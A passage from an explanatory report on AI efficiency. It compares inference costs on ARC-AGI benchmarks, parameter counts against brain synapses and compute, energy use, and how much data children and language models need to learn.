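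Li has also corrected the test. An earlier version deducted points for wrong answers, which made the most obscure questions look impossible for every model, and an audit later found 89 ambiguous questions. Li now calls the size estimates coarse, with a typical error band of a factor of three in either direction. An error that large matters when estimating the size of a single model, but much less for a trend across a hundred models.

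The distinction between facts and skills helps explain why running costs have fallen so much. Reasoning and following instructions seem to fit into ever smaller models, while obscure knowledge still takes many parameters. Storing a fact requires memory, but not necessarily much computation. Li found that in mixture-of-experts models, recall follows the total number of parameters more closely than the number active for each token. A small model can also look facts up instead of storing them.

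### More computation per answer

A developer can also improve a model's answers by letting it compute for longer, without enlarging the model or its training run. The model can write out a long chain of reasoning, an ability developers strengthen with reinforcement learning, or make many separate attempts. If a model solves a problem one time in ten and a program can identify a correct solution, at least one of 20 attempts will succeed 88 percent of the time, at 20 times the cost.

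Whether it is more efficient to use compute for training or for reasoning depends on how many questions the model will answer. Suppose a model with 100 billion active parameters writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning for each question, which takes 2 × 10^15 FLOP. If another 10^25 FLOP of training would make that reasoning unnecessary, the extra training would save compute overall only if the model answered more than 5 billion questions.

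OpenAI's o3 is an extreme case. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the ARC-AGI-1 visual puzzle test, reported in *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* that o3 scored 75.7 percent in December 2024, and 87.5 percent with 172 times as much compute. The extra compute roughly halved the errors. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the larger run cost about $3,000 per puzzle. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 model might be costlier to run than originally estimated* reports that o3 needed 1,024 attempts at each puzzle. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, gains typically level off as models think for longer.

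Extra thinking also does little to make up for knowledge a model lacks. Li compared 30 models with and without a reasoning mode and found that reasoning raised scores on obscure facts by an average of 2.3 points but did not help on the hardest questions.

Developers have used this option so heavily that the best models have become more expensive to run even as any given ability has become cheaper. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the cost of running the top-scoring model on their benchmarks rose 3- to 18-fold a year. When they held the cost of the test fixed, scores on the science questions improved only about half as fast among the models that offered the best value. Holding the cost fixed made much less difference in mathematics and software.

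### ARC-AGI and the price of solving something new

The AI researcher François Chollet designed ARC-AGI around a definition of intelligence from his paper *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He defined it as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, taking into account what it knew at the start, how much experience it had and how unfamiliar the new tasks were. He argued that skill at a task proves little about intelligence, because developers can produce almost any level of skill with enough training data or built-in knowledge.

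In the first two versions of the test, each puzzle shows a few colored grids before and after a hidden rule has changed them, and the solver must apply the rule to a new grid. The puzzles require almost no factual knowledge. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), each puzzle in ARC-AGI-2 was solved by at least two members of the public without special training. An online post, *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, reports that they were paid $5 per puzzle, plus $115 to $150 for showing up.

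ARC Prize publishes the cost of each run as a rough measure of efficiency. Its *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731* lists results at three levels of reasoning effort for a Chinese model from July 2026, one of the cheapest strong performers. The model scored 46 percent on ARC-AGI-2 at the lowest level and 61.4 percent at the highest.

| Date | Solver | Test | Score | Cost per puzzle | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
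| December 2024 | o3, larger run | ARC-AGI-1 | 87.5% | About $3,000 | ARC Prize; Gundlach and colleagues |
| July 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Flash | ARC-AGI-1 | 89.0% | $0.02 | ARC Prize |
| 2025 | Human testers | ARC-AGI-2 | About 60% on average | $5 plus fee | *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* |
| November 2025 | Best competition entry | ARC-AGI-2 | 24% | $0.20 | *ARC Prize 2025* |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 | ARC-AGI-2 | 52.9% | $1.90 | *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* |
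| July 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Flash | ARC-AGI-2 | 61.4% | $0.04 | ARC Prize |

On ARC-AGI-1, the cost of a score in the high eighties fell about 150,000-fold in 19 months, in large part because the o3 run was so extravagantly expensive. The fall on ARC-AGI-2 is more informative because GPT-5.2 was an ordinary commercial product. Less than eight months later, DeepSeek's model scored higher than GPT-5.2 at about a fiftieth of the cost, and at less than a hundredth of what the human testers earned per puzzle. Still, this comparison rests on one very cheap model and one test, and developers had plenty of time to train on similar puzzles.

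ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small games that come without instructions. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains how it measures efficiency. The score for each level is

(human actions / AI actions)²

with a maximum of 1, where the human figure comes from the second-best of ten first-time players. A model that takes 100 actions where the person took 10 therefore gets 1 percent. The formula ignores how much the model computes between actions, so a high score means that a model learns from little experience, but it may do so at great expense.

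At launch, every leading model scored below 1 percent. In July, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2 percent. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports a much smaller gain on a private set of similar games, which suggests some of the improvement came from training on the format.

GPT-6 Astra followed in September. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives it a score of 62.7 percent for $26,098 when it could carry forward only the notes it saved, and 99.9 percent for $18,817 when the software preserved its reasoning from one action to the next. The model took fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 percent of levels. The benchmark has 135 games, so the better run cost at least $139 per game. More reasoning effort could also lower the cost. With only its notes, the model scored 38.6 percent at medium effort and cost $48,090, because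 it needed more actions.

*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by November GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 100 percent with its reasoning preserved and 70.3 percent without. Low-priced models have not caught up on these games. ARC Prize's *Results* lists DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, from October, at 78.1 percent on ARC-AGI-2 but 5.81 percent on ARC-AGI-3. This is what one would expect if cheap models gain an ability only some time after expensive ones.

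Cost per task excludes prior training, which Chollet's definition counts as experience. ARC Prize's annual competition also leaves it out. The winning score on ARC-AGI-2 rose from 24.03 percent in 2025 to 91.25 percent in 2026. The winning system ran on open-source AI without internet access, according to the team's press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize*. Faisal also mentions a model that scored 35.69 percent on the competition's public leaderboard with 76 million parameters, less than a two-thousandth as many as GPT-3. Its developers trained it from scratch, so its ability did not come from a large language model.

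## Parameters, synapses and the computing power of the brain

Comparing models with one another can show whether they are becoming more efficient, but not how much more they could improve. The human brain provides an outside standard. It learns language, reasoning and much else on about 20 watts, and has far more connections than any known language model has parameters. Some researchers conclude that models already use their connections better than people do, while others conclude that models are still much too small.

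### Counting connections

The brain has about 86 billion neurons, cells that signal to one another with brief electrical pulses called spikes. Signals pass between neurons at junctions called synapses, and people learn largely by strengthening some synapses and weakening others. A parameter in an artificial network is similar to a synapse because it usually sets how strongly one unit influences another.

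The human brain is usually said to have 10^14 to 10^15 synapses. AI Impacts' *Scale of the Human Brain* traces these figures to their sources. Studies of tissue samples suggest that the neocortex, the brain's folded outer layer, has about 20 billion neurons with 7,000 synapses each, or 140 trillion synapses. The neocortex takes up about 80 percent of the brain's volume but uses only 44 percent of its energy. The whole brain would have about 180 trillion synapses if they are distributed in proportion to volume, or 320 trillion if they are distributed in proportion to energy use.

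Counts close to 10^15 synapses are harder to defend for an adult. One common calculation multiplies the number of neurons in the whole brain by 7,000 synapses each, although most neurons are small cells in the cerebellum with only a handful. Another figure of 10^15 is for a three-year-old, and the number of synapses declines with age. The often quoted 150 trillion covers only the cortex.

Moonshot AI's open model *Kimi K3* has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to its model card. Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro* reports that its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, has the same total but uses only 104 billion for each token. Before Kimi K3, the largest Chinese models were DeepSeek's V4-Pro and Meituan's LongCat-2.0, with 1.6 trillion each, according to Prothom Alo's *China's Moonshot unveils world's largest open AI model*.

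OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish the sizes of their leading models. Li, who infers size from how many questions about obscure facts a model answers correctly, estimates 5.3 trillion parameters for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro and 3.5 trillion for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. The 90 percent interval for GPT-5.5 Pro runs from 1.7 to 17.1 trillion. The largest closed models could therefore have ten trillion parameters, but that is nearly twice Li's highest central estimate.

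Dividing 150 trillion synapses by 10 trillion parameters gives a ratio of 15 to 1. With Kimi K3 the ratio is 54 to 1, and with GPT-3 it was about 860 to 1.

### What one synapse is worth

These ratios treat a synapse and a parameter as equivalent. The table shows how the ratio changes under other assumptions.

| What is compared | Brain | Model | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synapses in the cortex and total parameters | 150 trillion | 10 trillion | 15 to 1 |
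| Highest common synapse count and total parameters | 1,000 trillion | 10 trillion | 100 to 1 |
| Bits, at 4.7 per synapse and 2 to 3.6 per parameter | 705 trillion | 20 to 36 trillion | 20 or 35 to 1 |
| All cortical synapses and the active parameters of Kimi K3.1 Pro | 150 trillion | 104 billion | 1,400 to 1 |
| Cortical synapses used in a tenth of a second and the same active parameters | 10.5 trillion | 104 billion | 100 to 1 |
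| Cortical synapses, each counted as 1,000 parameters | 150,000 trillion | 10 trillion | 15,000 to 1 |
| Synapses in the language areas only and total parameters | 9 to 15 trillion | 10 trillion | About 1 to 1 |

The 4.7 bits per synapse comes from measurements of how much synapses vary, and corresponds to about 26 distinguishable strengths. *More than MACs* (Olin-Ammentorp, 2025) uses it to estimate that the whole brain can hold 59 to 590 terabytes. The 2 to 3.6 bits per parameter come from experiments on how much models actually memorize, so the comparison is between a synapse's capacity and the amount a parameter stores in practice. A parameter commonly takes up 8 or 16 bits in a computer, so by that measure it can hold more than a synapse.

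Counting only active parameters makes the model look tiny beside the brain, but the comparison is unfair unless it also excludes the brain's idle synapses. Neurons fire about 0.7 times a second on average, so only about 7 percent of synapses carry a spike in any tenth of a second. Total counts are better for comparing knowledge, because a model's recall of facts depends more closely on its total parameters than on its active ones.

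The 15,000-to-1 ratio reflects the complexity of neurons. In 2021 David Beniaguev and colleagues found that an artificial network needed five to eight layers to imitate a detailed simulation of a single cortical neuron. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, a speculative essay on why brains and artificial networks differ, notes that many people take such findings to mean that one synapse equals thousands of parameters. The essay argues that this is unlikely, because GPT-3 would then have less than a hundred-thousandth of the brain's capacity. If abilities were proportional to capacity, people would have at least about 100,000 further abilities, each as large as everything GPT-3 can do, and it is hard to think what they would be. Imitating all of a neuron's electrical behavior may also take a much larger network than doing the useful part of its work.

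At the other extreme, one can compare a language model with only the parts of the brain that handle language. The classic language regions, Broca's and Wernicke's areas, cover about 6 percent of the cortex, and a looser definition might include 10 percent. But models also write software and solve math problems, which in people depend on other regions too. The language areas alone are therefore too low a standard for current models, though much of the whole cortex handles vision and movement, which language models don't need.

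### Operations per second

Connections can also differ in how often they are used, so some researchers compare computing speed instead. The standard reference is Joseph Carlsmith's 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, which uses four methods to estimate the brain's computing power.

The first counts the spikes that pass through synapses. The brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, each receiving 0.1 to 1 spikes a second, which makes 10^13 to 10^15 spikes a second in total. Carlsmith allows 1 to 100 FLOP to reproduce the effect of each spike, which gives 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP per second.

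The second method takes a part of the brain whose work a computer can do, measures the computation the computer needs, and scales that up to the whole brain. In an early example, the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that matching the retina takes about a billion instructions a second. The brain is about 100,000 times larger than the retina, so he estimated 10^14 instructions a second for the whole brain.

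The third method uses physics to set an upper limit on the brain's computing power. Erasing one bit of information at body temperature takes at least 3 × 10^−21 joules, so a brain running on 20 watts can erase at most about 7 × 10^21 bits a second. If every operation erases at least one bit, the brain can perform at most that many operations a second. The true number could be far lower, because neurons also spend energy on things other than computing, such as carrying a signal along a nerve fiber.

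The remaining method, which is less developed than the others, starts from how much information moves around the brain and looks for computers that move a similar amount internally. Taking all four methods together, Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP per second is enough to match the brain, given the right software, and saw less than a 10 percent chance that more than 10^21 is needed.

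A model with 200 billion active parameters that writes 50 tokens a second uses

2 × 200 billion × 50 = 2 × 10^13 FLOP per second

That is a fiftieth of Carlsmith's central figure. At the low end of the range from counting signals, the model would use twice as much computing power as the brain, and at the high end a five-thousandth as much.

The model also produces words about 11 times as fast as a person speaks. It uses about 5 × 10^11 FLOP per word, while the brain, at 10^15 FLOP per second, uses 3 × 10^14, more than 500 times as much. A model that reasons before answering can lose much of this advantage. If it generated several hundred hidden tokens for each word of its answer, it would use about as much computation per word as the brain. The brain's figure also includes the computation for seeing, hearing and controlling the body while a person talks.

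### A lifetime of computation

Thirty years is about 9.5 × 10^8 seconds. At 10^15 FLOP per second, a person's brain will have performed about 10^24 FLOP by the age of 30, around three times as much as GPT-3's training used.

The largest training runs now use far more computation than that total. In February 2025, xAI's Grok 3 became the first model in Epoch AI's records to exceed 10^26 FLOP, at least a hundred times the computation of 30 years of human life. Grok 4 took about 500 times as much as those 30 years. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027. On these numbers, the brain learns much more per unit of computation, unless one gives models credit for the enormous range of subjects they cover.

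The result depends heavily on the estimate for the brain. Carlsmith's range from counting signals gives a lifetime total of 10^22 to 10^26 FLOP. The AI researcher David Dalrymple, known as davidad, argues for about 1,000 FLOP per synapse per second when the brain's learning is included, because slow chemical changes inside neurons affect what they learn. With 10^14 synapses, that comes to about 10^26 FLOP over 30 years, roughly level with Grok 3. His estimate would be much lower for a brain that no longer had to learn.

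Counting only the language areas, at a tenth of the total, lowers the estimate from 10^24 FLOP to 10^23, a third of what GPT-3 used. By this comparison, even GPT-3, which was far less capable than current models, took more computation than a person needs to master language.

A newborn also starts with a brain shaped by evolution, and the lifetime total leaves out evolution's contribution. Forecasters who use biological anchors, which are estimates of AI's computing needs based on living things, disagree about how to count that contribution.

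A company can run as many copies of a trained model as its chips allow, whereas every person has to learn from the beginning. Running the model with 200 billion active parameters at 50 tokens a second for a year takes about 6 × 10^20 FLOP, so a training run of 10^26 FLOP takes as much computation as running a single copy for 160,000 years. For a person, 20 years of growing up takes only 20 times as much computation as one year of adult work. But if customers use the model enough, training makes up a smaller share of its total computation than growing up does of a person's.

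### Energy and memory

A single H100 chip can draw 700 watts, 35 times as much as a brain, and people usually cite this difference in energy use as the brain's clearest advantage. But the chip also produces far more text.

Olin-Ammentorp therefore compares the energy used per word. A person speaks about 200 words a minute, so a brain running on 20 watts uses about 6 joules per word. This counts all of the brain's energy, because a person cannot switch off the rest of the brain while talking. Twelve language models running on recent Nvidia chips used significantly less energy per word. Their advantage shrinks when they reason before answering. Generating ten hidden tokens for every token of the answer would multiply the energy per word by 11.

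The brain uses less energy per operation than most AI chips. If each synapse receives 0.7 spikes a second, a brain running on 20 watts performs 3.5 to 35 trillion synaptic operations per joule. Most of the 170 AI chips in a survey that Olin-Ammentorp used fall below even the lower figure, but some that calculate with 4-bit or 8-bit numbers approach or exceed it. He expects that chips may catch up within a decade if current trends continue.

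That comparison counts a synaptic operation as one multiplication, but synapses may do more. If the brain does the equivalent of 10^15 FLOP per second, it does 5 × 10^13 FLOP per joule, about 35 times as much as an H100 working at full speed with 16-bit numbers.

Training widens the gap. The brain uses about 5.3 megawatt-hours in 30 years. A training run of 10^26 FLOP on H100 chips at 40 percent of their peak speed would use nearly 50 gigawatt-hours, about 9,000 times as much, not counting cooling and other equipment.

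Energy may matter less to the economics of AI than these ratios suggest. Steven Byrnes, whose estimates of software progress are among the lowest, notes that a machine using 1,000 times as much power as the brain would cost only about $2 an hour in electricity, at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour.

The low energy use per word also depends on serving many people at once. To write each token, a chip has to read the model's active parameters from memory, and one reading can serve a whole batch of requests. Olin-Ammentorp describes the energy per token as roughly

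E(b) = (m × b + k) / b

Here b is the number of requests in the batch, m is the energy each request needs for its own calculations, and k is the energy used to fetch the parameters. A request processed alone accounts for all of k, while each request in a batch of 100 accounts for a hundredth of it, but larger batches make every user wait longer for the next token.

A dense model with 10 billion parameters, stored at 8 bits each, takes up 10 gigabytes. The H100's memory delivers at most 3.3 terabytes a second, so the chip can read the whole model 330 times a second and generate up to 330 tokens a second for a single user. The arithmetic for those tokens uses less than 1 percent of the chip's computing capacity.

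The brain avoids this problem because its synapses both store information and help compute. It can follow a single conversation efficiently and without delay while learning from it. It can also store 200 to 2,000 times as much as the largest single chip in the survey, which holds 288 gigabytes. Much of the brain's energy advantage may therefore come from its hardware, and a better learning algorithm running on today's chips would not reproduce that part.

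### More knowledge in fewer connections

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, argued in 2023 that GPT-4 knew hundreds of times more than any one person, even though it had at most about a trillion connections and the brain has about 100 trillion. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* quotes his suggestion that GPT-4 might have "a much better learning algorithm than us".

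That algorithm is backpropagation, which works backwards through the network to calculate how each parameter should change to reduce the error. Hinton's figures, taken literally, imply that GPT-4 stored tens of thousands of times more knowledge per connection than the brain. The exact number means little, because nobody has measured a person's total knowledge in the same units as a model's. But no person could match the breadth of a leading model across law, chemistry, programming and dozens of languages, and even a 10-trillion-parameter model has far fewer connections than the brain.

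The essay offers some further support from tests of the many proposed learning rules that neurons could plausibly follow. These rules have done no better than backpropagation, and often worse, though the brain could have a better one that nobody has found yet.

Hinton's inference has two problems. The brain uses many of its connections for things that a test of knowledge doesn't measure, such as recognizing a face in poor light or catching a ball. And a model has read far more text than anyone could in a lifetime, so it would probably know more even if its learning algorithm were worse than the brain's. An algorithm can pack a lot into each connection and still need many examples to learn anything. Hinton's comparison is good evidence that a model's algorithm packs a lot into each connection, but not that it can learn a new job from a few examples.

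### Whether one graphics card is enough

Byrnes agrees that the brain's connections hold little knowledge, but he draws a different conclusion. In 2023 he argued that a gaming computer with a single Nvidia RTX 4090 graphics card could probably run an AI able to do science as well as the mathematician John von Neumann, at human speed. He had in mind an algorithm closer to the brain's, not a language model. Nobody has invented such an algorithm yet, and his claim assumes that researchers would have spent a few years making it efficient.

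To estimate the computing speed required, Byrnes starts with Carlsmith's count of signals. He thinks 10^13 to 10^14 spikes per second is the better range and allows one FLOP per spike, which gives at most 10^14 FLOP per second. The RTX 4090 can do about 8.3 × 10^13 FLOP per second. Byrnes expects the real requirement to be much lower, perhaps by a factor of 100, because a programmer who understood what neurons compute would not have to imitate the neurons themselves.

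Byrnes compares this to running games from the Super Nintendo, a 1990 console with a processor that ran at about 3 megahertz. An exact imitation of the console needed a computer a thousand times faster, but programs that imitated it just well enough to play the games ran on 25-megahertz computers in the 1990s. The comparison makes a large reduction in computing power plausible, but Byrnes admits he has no justification for the factor of 100.

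Memory is the more controversial part of the argument. Byrnes guesses that about a tenth of the cortex stores the kind of knowledge in a 2022 language model, and that this knowledge would compress to about 10 billion bits. The whole cortex would then hold about 100 billion bits, or roughly 10 gigabytes, which is a thousandth of a bit per synapse. As a check, he notes that a person who permanently stored 100 bits every second for 25 years would accumulate about the same amount.

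On this estimate, the brain has room for thousands of times more information than it stores. Byrnes suggests several reasons. In an artificial vision network, one small set of parameters can detect edges everywhere in an image, while hundreds of thousands of patches of visual cortex must each learn to do it. The brain may also need a thousand synapses to use one piece of information in a thousand calculations. And it may need spare connections, because synapses often fail to transmit and neurons die.

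If Byrnes is right, the ratio of 15 to 1 is badly misleading, because at 2 bits per parameter, a model with 10 trillion parameters could hold 200 times as much information as the brain.

One reader objected that he had assumed his conclusion. The calculation treats a 2022 language model as already containing what a person needs for human-level language, but how much capacity that takes is the question in dispute. Extra capacity may also help a network learn, even if what it learns would fit in less space. The check based on 100 bits a second avoids the first objection, but it is also a guess, and it covers only what goes into memory, not the working space needed to use it.

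Other readers, some of whom work on AI hardware, objected that the card could not use its speed, because graphics cards are fastest when multiplying dense blocks of numbers. Each neuron in the brain connects to only a tiny fraction of the others, so a dense block representing those connections would be mostly zeros. By one reader's estimate, the card would have to process at least 10^15 entries 100 times a second, or 10^17 FLOP per second, about a thousand times more than Byrnes allows.

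Memory traffic is a separate obstacle. If every synaptic operation needs about one byte from memory, 10^14 operations a second require 10^14 bytes a second. An RTX 4090 reads only 10^12 bytes a second, so matching that rate would take 100 cards. Using another reader's count of 68 trillion connections, storing one byte for each would fill the memory of about 850 H100 chips.

Byrnes replies that all these figures depend on the assumption that a computer must copy the brain connection by connection. If the brain stores only 10 gigabytes of information, the card can read all of it 100 times a second. The brain probably doesn't use most of that information at any moment, which is why people sometimes need a hint before they remember something.

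He also questions whether the brain's many synapses save it computation, as some of his critics believe. By his estimate, GPT-3 does about ten times as much thinking per FLOP as the brain's language areas, if processing one token is comparable to 0.3 seconds of human thought. But his estimate of 3 × 10^11 FLOP for a forward and backward pass through GPT-3 is too low. At 6 FLOP per parameter, it takes about 10^12. That cuts the advantage to about threefold, which is too small to mean much because the unit of thought is so loosely defined.

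The hardware objections are convincing against simulating a brain on a graphics card. They are much weaker against Byrnes's estimate, which depends on an algorithm that may need neither the zeros nor the separate synapses. But nobody has that algorithm, so nobody can test whether it would fit. Byrnes lowered his confidence after hearing some of the objections.

### The case for much larger models

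Some researchers suspect from the same counts that today's models are far too small. In *Physical Foundation Models*, Wright, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out that the brain has about 10^14 synapses and that its neurons are much more complex than artificial ones. They consider it a reasonable hypothesis that human-level intelligence needs 10^15 parameters, or perhaps even 10^18 or 10^21, but do not claim to know. They are mainly interested in hardware that could run models of this size, such as blocks of glass whose internal structure would encode the parameters.

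Ordinary computers could not run the larger of these models at a useful speed. At one byte per parameter, a model with 10^18 parameters would take up an exabyte, and reading them all once at a trillion bits a second would take about 90 days.

Training would be an obstacle even at the smallest of these sizes. By the rule of 20 training tokens per parameter, a model with 10^15 parameters would need 2 × 10^16 tokens and 1.2 × 10^32 FLOP, about 240,000 times the computation used to train Grok 4.

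*Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* proposes a way around this. Because larger models learn more from each example, it suggests training extremely large models on small, carefully selected datasets for relatively few steps, with unusually large changes to the parameters at each step. Such a model would memorize little and perform poorly for most of its training, but might then begin to generalize as well as people do. The essay presents this as speculation. Whether the brain's size explains how it learns from so little data is a separate question from how much knowledge it stores.

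The essay also mentions evidence that intelligence does not depend closely on the number of connections. Brain volume has only a small effect on intelligence among people, and a child who loses an entire hemisphere early in life can still develop well. Ravens and parrots show complex behavior despite very small brains. These cases weaken the argument that a model must match the human synapse count, although even a raven has far more neurons than are needed to store a few gigabytes of facts.

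## How much data people and models need to learn

People learn language from far fewer words than models do. *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models* (Frank, 2023) gives rough limits on how many words a person takes in. A child in a talkative home hears about a million words a month, or 60 million by age 5 and a little over 200 million by age 20. Steady reading could raise the total to 400 million. A child who hears little speech may reach only 30 million by age 20, yet can still learn the rules of a new board game at school.

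Alibaba trained Qwen3 on 36 trillion tokens, or about 27 trillion words, which is 70,000 to 900,000 times as many as a 20-year-old has encountered. Frank estimated that the models of 2020 to 2022 were trained on about 1,000 to 100,000 times as much language as a person receives. Training sets have grown since then, and Qwen3 used 120 times as much text as GPT-3. Models need less and less compute to reach a given ability, but developers have not achieved this by training them on less text.

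### Whether data efficiency has improved

In *The data black hole at the center of AI* (June 2026), the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel argues that models have made little clear progress in learning from less data. He thinks developers have mostly broadened and improved the data instead, partly through reinforcement learning. A model may attempt each task hundreds or thousands of times, and Patel sees training on the correct attempts as a way to turn compute into data.

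The method works only if the model already has some chance of success, so developers also pay experts to write worked examples. Patel says each skill takes at least hundreds of experts and mentions job listings for people who turn old documents into polished Word files. A student, by contrast, might practice a textbook problem once or twice.

He also points out that open models trail the best closed ones by only about four months. From this he infers that data accounts for most progress, since competitors can copy data by collecting a model's answers but cannot copy its training methods that way. The inference is weak because a company that trains on a rival's answers picks up some of the rival's ability whether that ability came from better data or better methods.

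The NanoGPT speed contest suggests that methods have improved too. Using a fixed dataset, entrants cut the operations needed for training nearly 30-fold, probably in large part by training on fewer tokens. But those models were very small, and a 30-fold reduction is small compared with the 100,000-fold gap between models and people.

Others argue that most of the gap comes from unfair comparisons. An adult who picks up a new skill in a few hours has decades of experience, while a new network starts from random numbers. Developers have also had so much text that they have had little reason to use it efficiently. People who hold this view expect familiar methods to close much of the remaining gap, usually by using more compute on each example.

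### Evolution and the size of the genome

Evolution may have given people the equivalent of earlier training. Patel objects that the genome is too small to store it. The genome has about 3 billion base pairs, which could hold 750 megabytes at 2 bits each, and only part of it concerns the brain, while the parameters of a leading model fill terabytes.

The objection rules out inheriting anything like a trained model, but not a better way to learn. The program that trains a model is also tiny compared with the model it produces. Patel himself suggests that evolution found good settings for the brain's learning and good goals for it to pursue. Frank mentions the theory that infants start with a basic grasp of objects, agents and events, perhaps because of how their brains are wired. A small genome could encode such settings, goals and wiring.

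Animals clearly inherit some skills. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* notes that some prey animals walk within minutes or hours of birth, while a human baby takes more than 5,000 hours to start crawling. People seem to be born with fewer skills than many less intelligent animals. If evolution mainly gave people a better way to learn, that may well explain why they need less data than models. It would also mean that a better learning method exists and that current models lack it.

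### What the senses add

Words are a small part of what a child takes in. Each optic nerve has about a million fibers, and measurements on guinea pigs suggest that a fiber carries about 10 bits a second. Since the two eyes see mostly the same things, together they may deliver about 12 million bits a second. A child is awake for about 200 million seconds before turning 12, so the eyes would deliver about 2.4 × 10^15 bits in that time. A training set of 40 trillion tokens holds about 1.6 × 10^14 bits, at 4 bits per token. By this count, the child has received about 15 times as much information as a model trained on that set.

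Other estimates are far lower, because most of what people see repeats what they saw a moment earlier. Patel estimates that all the sensory input a person receives by adulthood amounts to tens to hundreds of billions of tokens, at most a few percent of the same training set. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* calls the raw bit rate meaningless, since an image seems to compress to a few hundred or a few thousand tokens.

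Both essays point out that losing a sense does not make people much less intelligent in general, and this evidence does not depend on these counts. Steven Byrnes thinks vision supplies more than 99 percent of the data the senses send to the brain, though he has not checked the figure. If he is right, people blind from birth receive less than 1 percent of the usual sensory data, and their intelligence is strong evidence against the idea that people learn quickly because they receive so much of it. It is weaker evidence against the value of experience itself, because a blind child still moves around, handles objects and hears people talk about them.

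Patel also claims that deaf people who sign and read take in far fewer than 200 million tokens of language. He cites no study, and a deaf child in a fluent signing family may see about as much language as other children hear.

Adding pictures has not yet made models learn like children either. BabyLM, a yearly contest in training models on about as many words as a child encounters, used to have a separate track for text with images. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that no entry in that track beat the organizers' own models in 2024. The track's only entry in 2025 scored 26.7 on visual tasks, against 49.7 for the better of the organizers' models. The organizers suspect that the image data they supplied was partly to blame.

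Experiments with recordings from children have given mixed results. The EgoBabyVLM test uses about a thousand hours of video from cameras worn by babies and toddlers. According to DonanımHaber's *En gelişmiş yapay zeka bile henüz bir bebek kadar zeki değil*, advanced models did worse than expected on this messy footage. Pplware's *Esta IA aprendeu milhares de palavras apenas a ouvir um bebé* describes a more successful experiment at Princeton with recordings from children's first 1,000 days. Helped by a method that replayed short stretches of audio, the models learned to recognize thousands of words, though recognizing a word is much easier than using it.

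Children may also benefit from how adults teach them, simplifying their speech and responding to what a child says. In 2025 BabyLM let entrants train a small model with feedback from a larger one. The best of these entries scored 54.4 on language tasks, but one of the organizers' models scored 63.0 after training on ordinary text within the same 100-million-word limit. Many entrants tried ordering the text from easy to hard, but Charpentier and colleagues found that changes to the network or its training task worked better.

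### What people already know

Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, measured how much people rely on prior knowledge when they learn something new. They built a simple game in which the player climbs ladders, avoids spikes and enemies, fetches a key and opens a door. They then made versions that changed how the game looked, or in one case how the ladders worked, but kept the layout and goal. A different group of 120 people played each version without being told the goal.

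| Change to the game | Average time (minutes) | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Ladders need an unfamiliar series of key presses | 3.6 | 6 |
| Plain blocks replace the pictures of objects | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Background patterns hide which surfaces hold the player | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Misleading pictures, such as ice cream for spikes | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Background patterns, and no two platforms or ladders look alike | 7.6 | 14.8 |
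| Plain blocks, hidden among decoys | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| All visual clues about objects hidden | 20 | 40 |

In the original game, nearly everyone fetched the key before going to the door. With plain blocks, only 42 of the 120 players did. In the hardest version, people moved almost at random, and many said they could finish only by memorizing the game. So many gave up that the researchers had to raise the pay.

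Hiding the clues made people about 11 times slower in the full game. That game was too large for a learning program to solve, so the researchers could compare people with a program only on a smaller one. People finished the smaller game in about 3,000 actions, or 6,500 when new graphics hid what the objects were. A program that learned by trial and error took about 4 million actions with either set of graphics, so hiding the clues cut the human advantage from about 1,300-fold to 600-fold.

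This is good evidence that prior knowledge matters, but it leaves most of the gap in the smaller game unexplained. Even in the hardest version, players knew that things fall and that the left arrow key moves a character left, so the experiment cannot show how people would do without any prior knowledge. The program also dates from 2017, and newer ones learn some games from much less play.

### Learning from the prompt

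If prior knowledge makes people learn quickly, trained models should learn quickly too, and in some ways they do. A leading model can often use a new notation correctly after one example, or unfamiliar software after reading its manual once. GPT-6 Astra also completed most levels of ARC-AGI-3's unfamiliar games in fewer actions than the median human tester. These results partly answer Patel's argument that even a pretrained model needs a hundred professors to learn a new programming language, while an educated adult does not.

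But a model has to train on a lot of text before it can learn this way. Charpentier and colleagues cite a finding that the parts of a network that make this possible develop only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, roughly 10 to 20 times the language a person hears by age 20. BabyLM's organizers looked into testing small models with prompts alone, instead of training them further on each task, but concluded that the models had been trained on too little text to learn reliably from a prompt.

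Examples in a prompt may also bring out existing abilities more than they create new ones. In *LittleLearner*, Li, Zeller and colleagues (2026) trained models on 88 billion tokens of text filtered to match the American elementary school curriculum. Larger model size, examples in the prompt and later training on mathematics all improved results on material the curriculum covered, but none helped much with harder material. The largest model had only 5 billion parameters, and much larger ones might behave differently.

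A person who reads a manual keeps what they learn. A model's parameters do not change while it answers, so it has to read the manual again in the next conversation unless its developer trains it further.

### How much data a larger model would save

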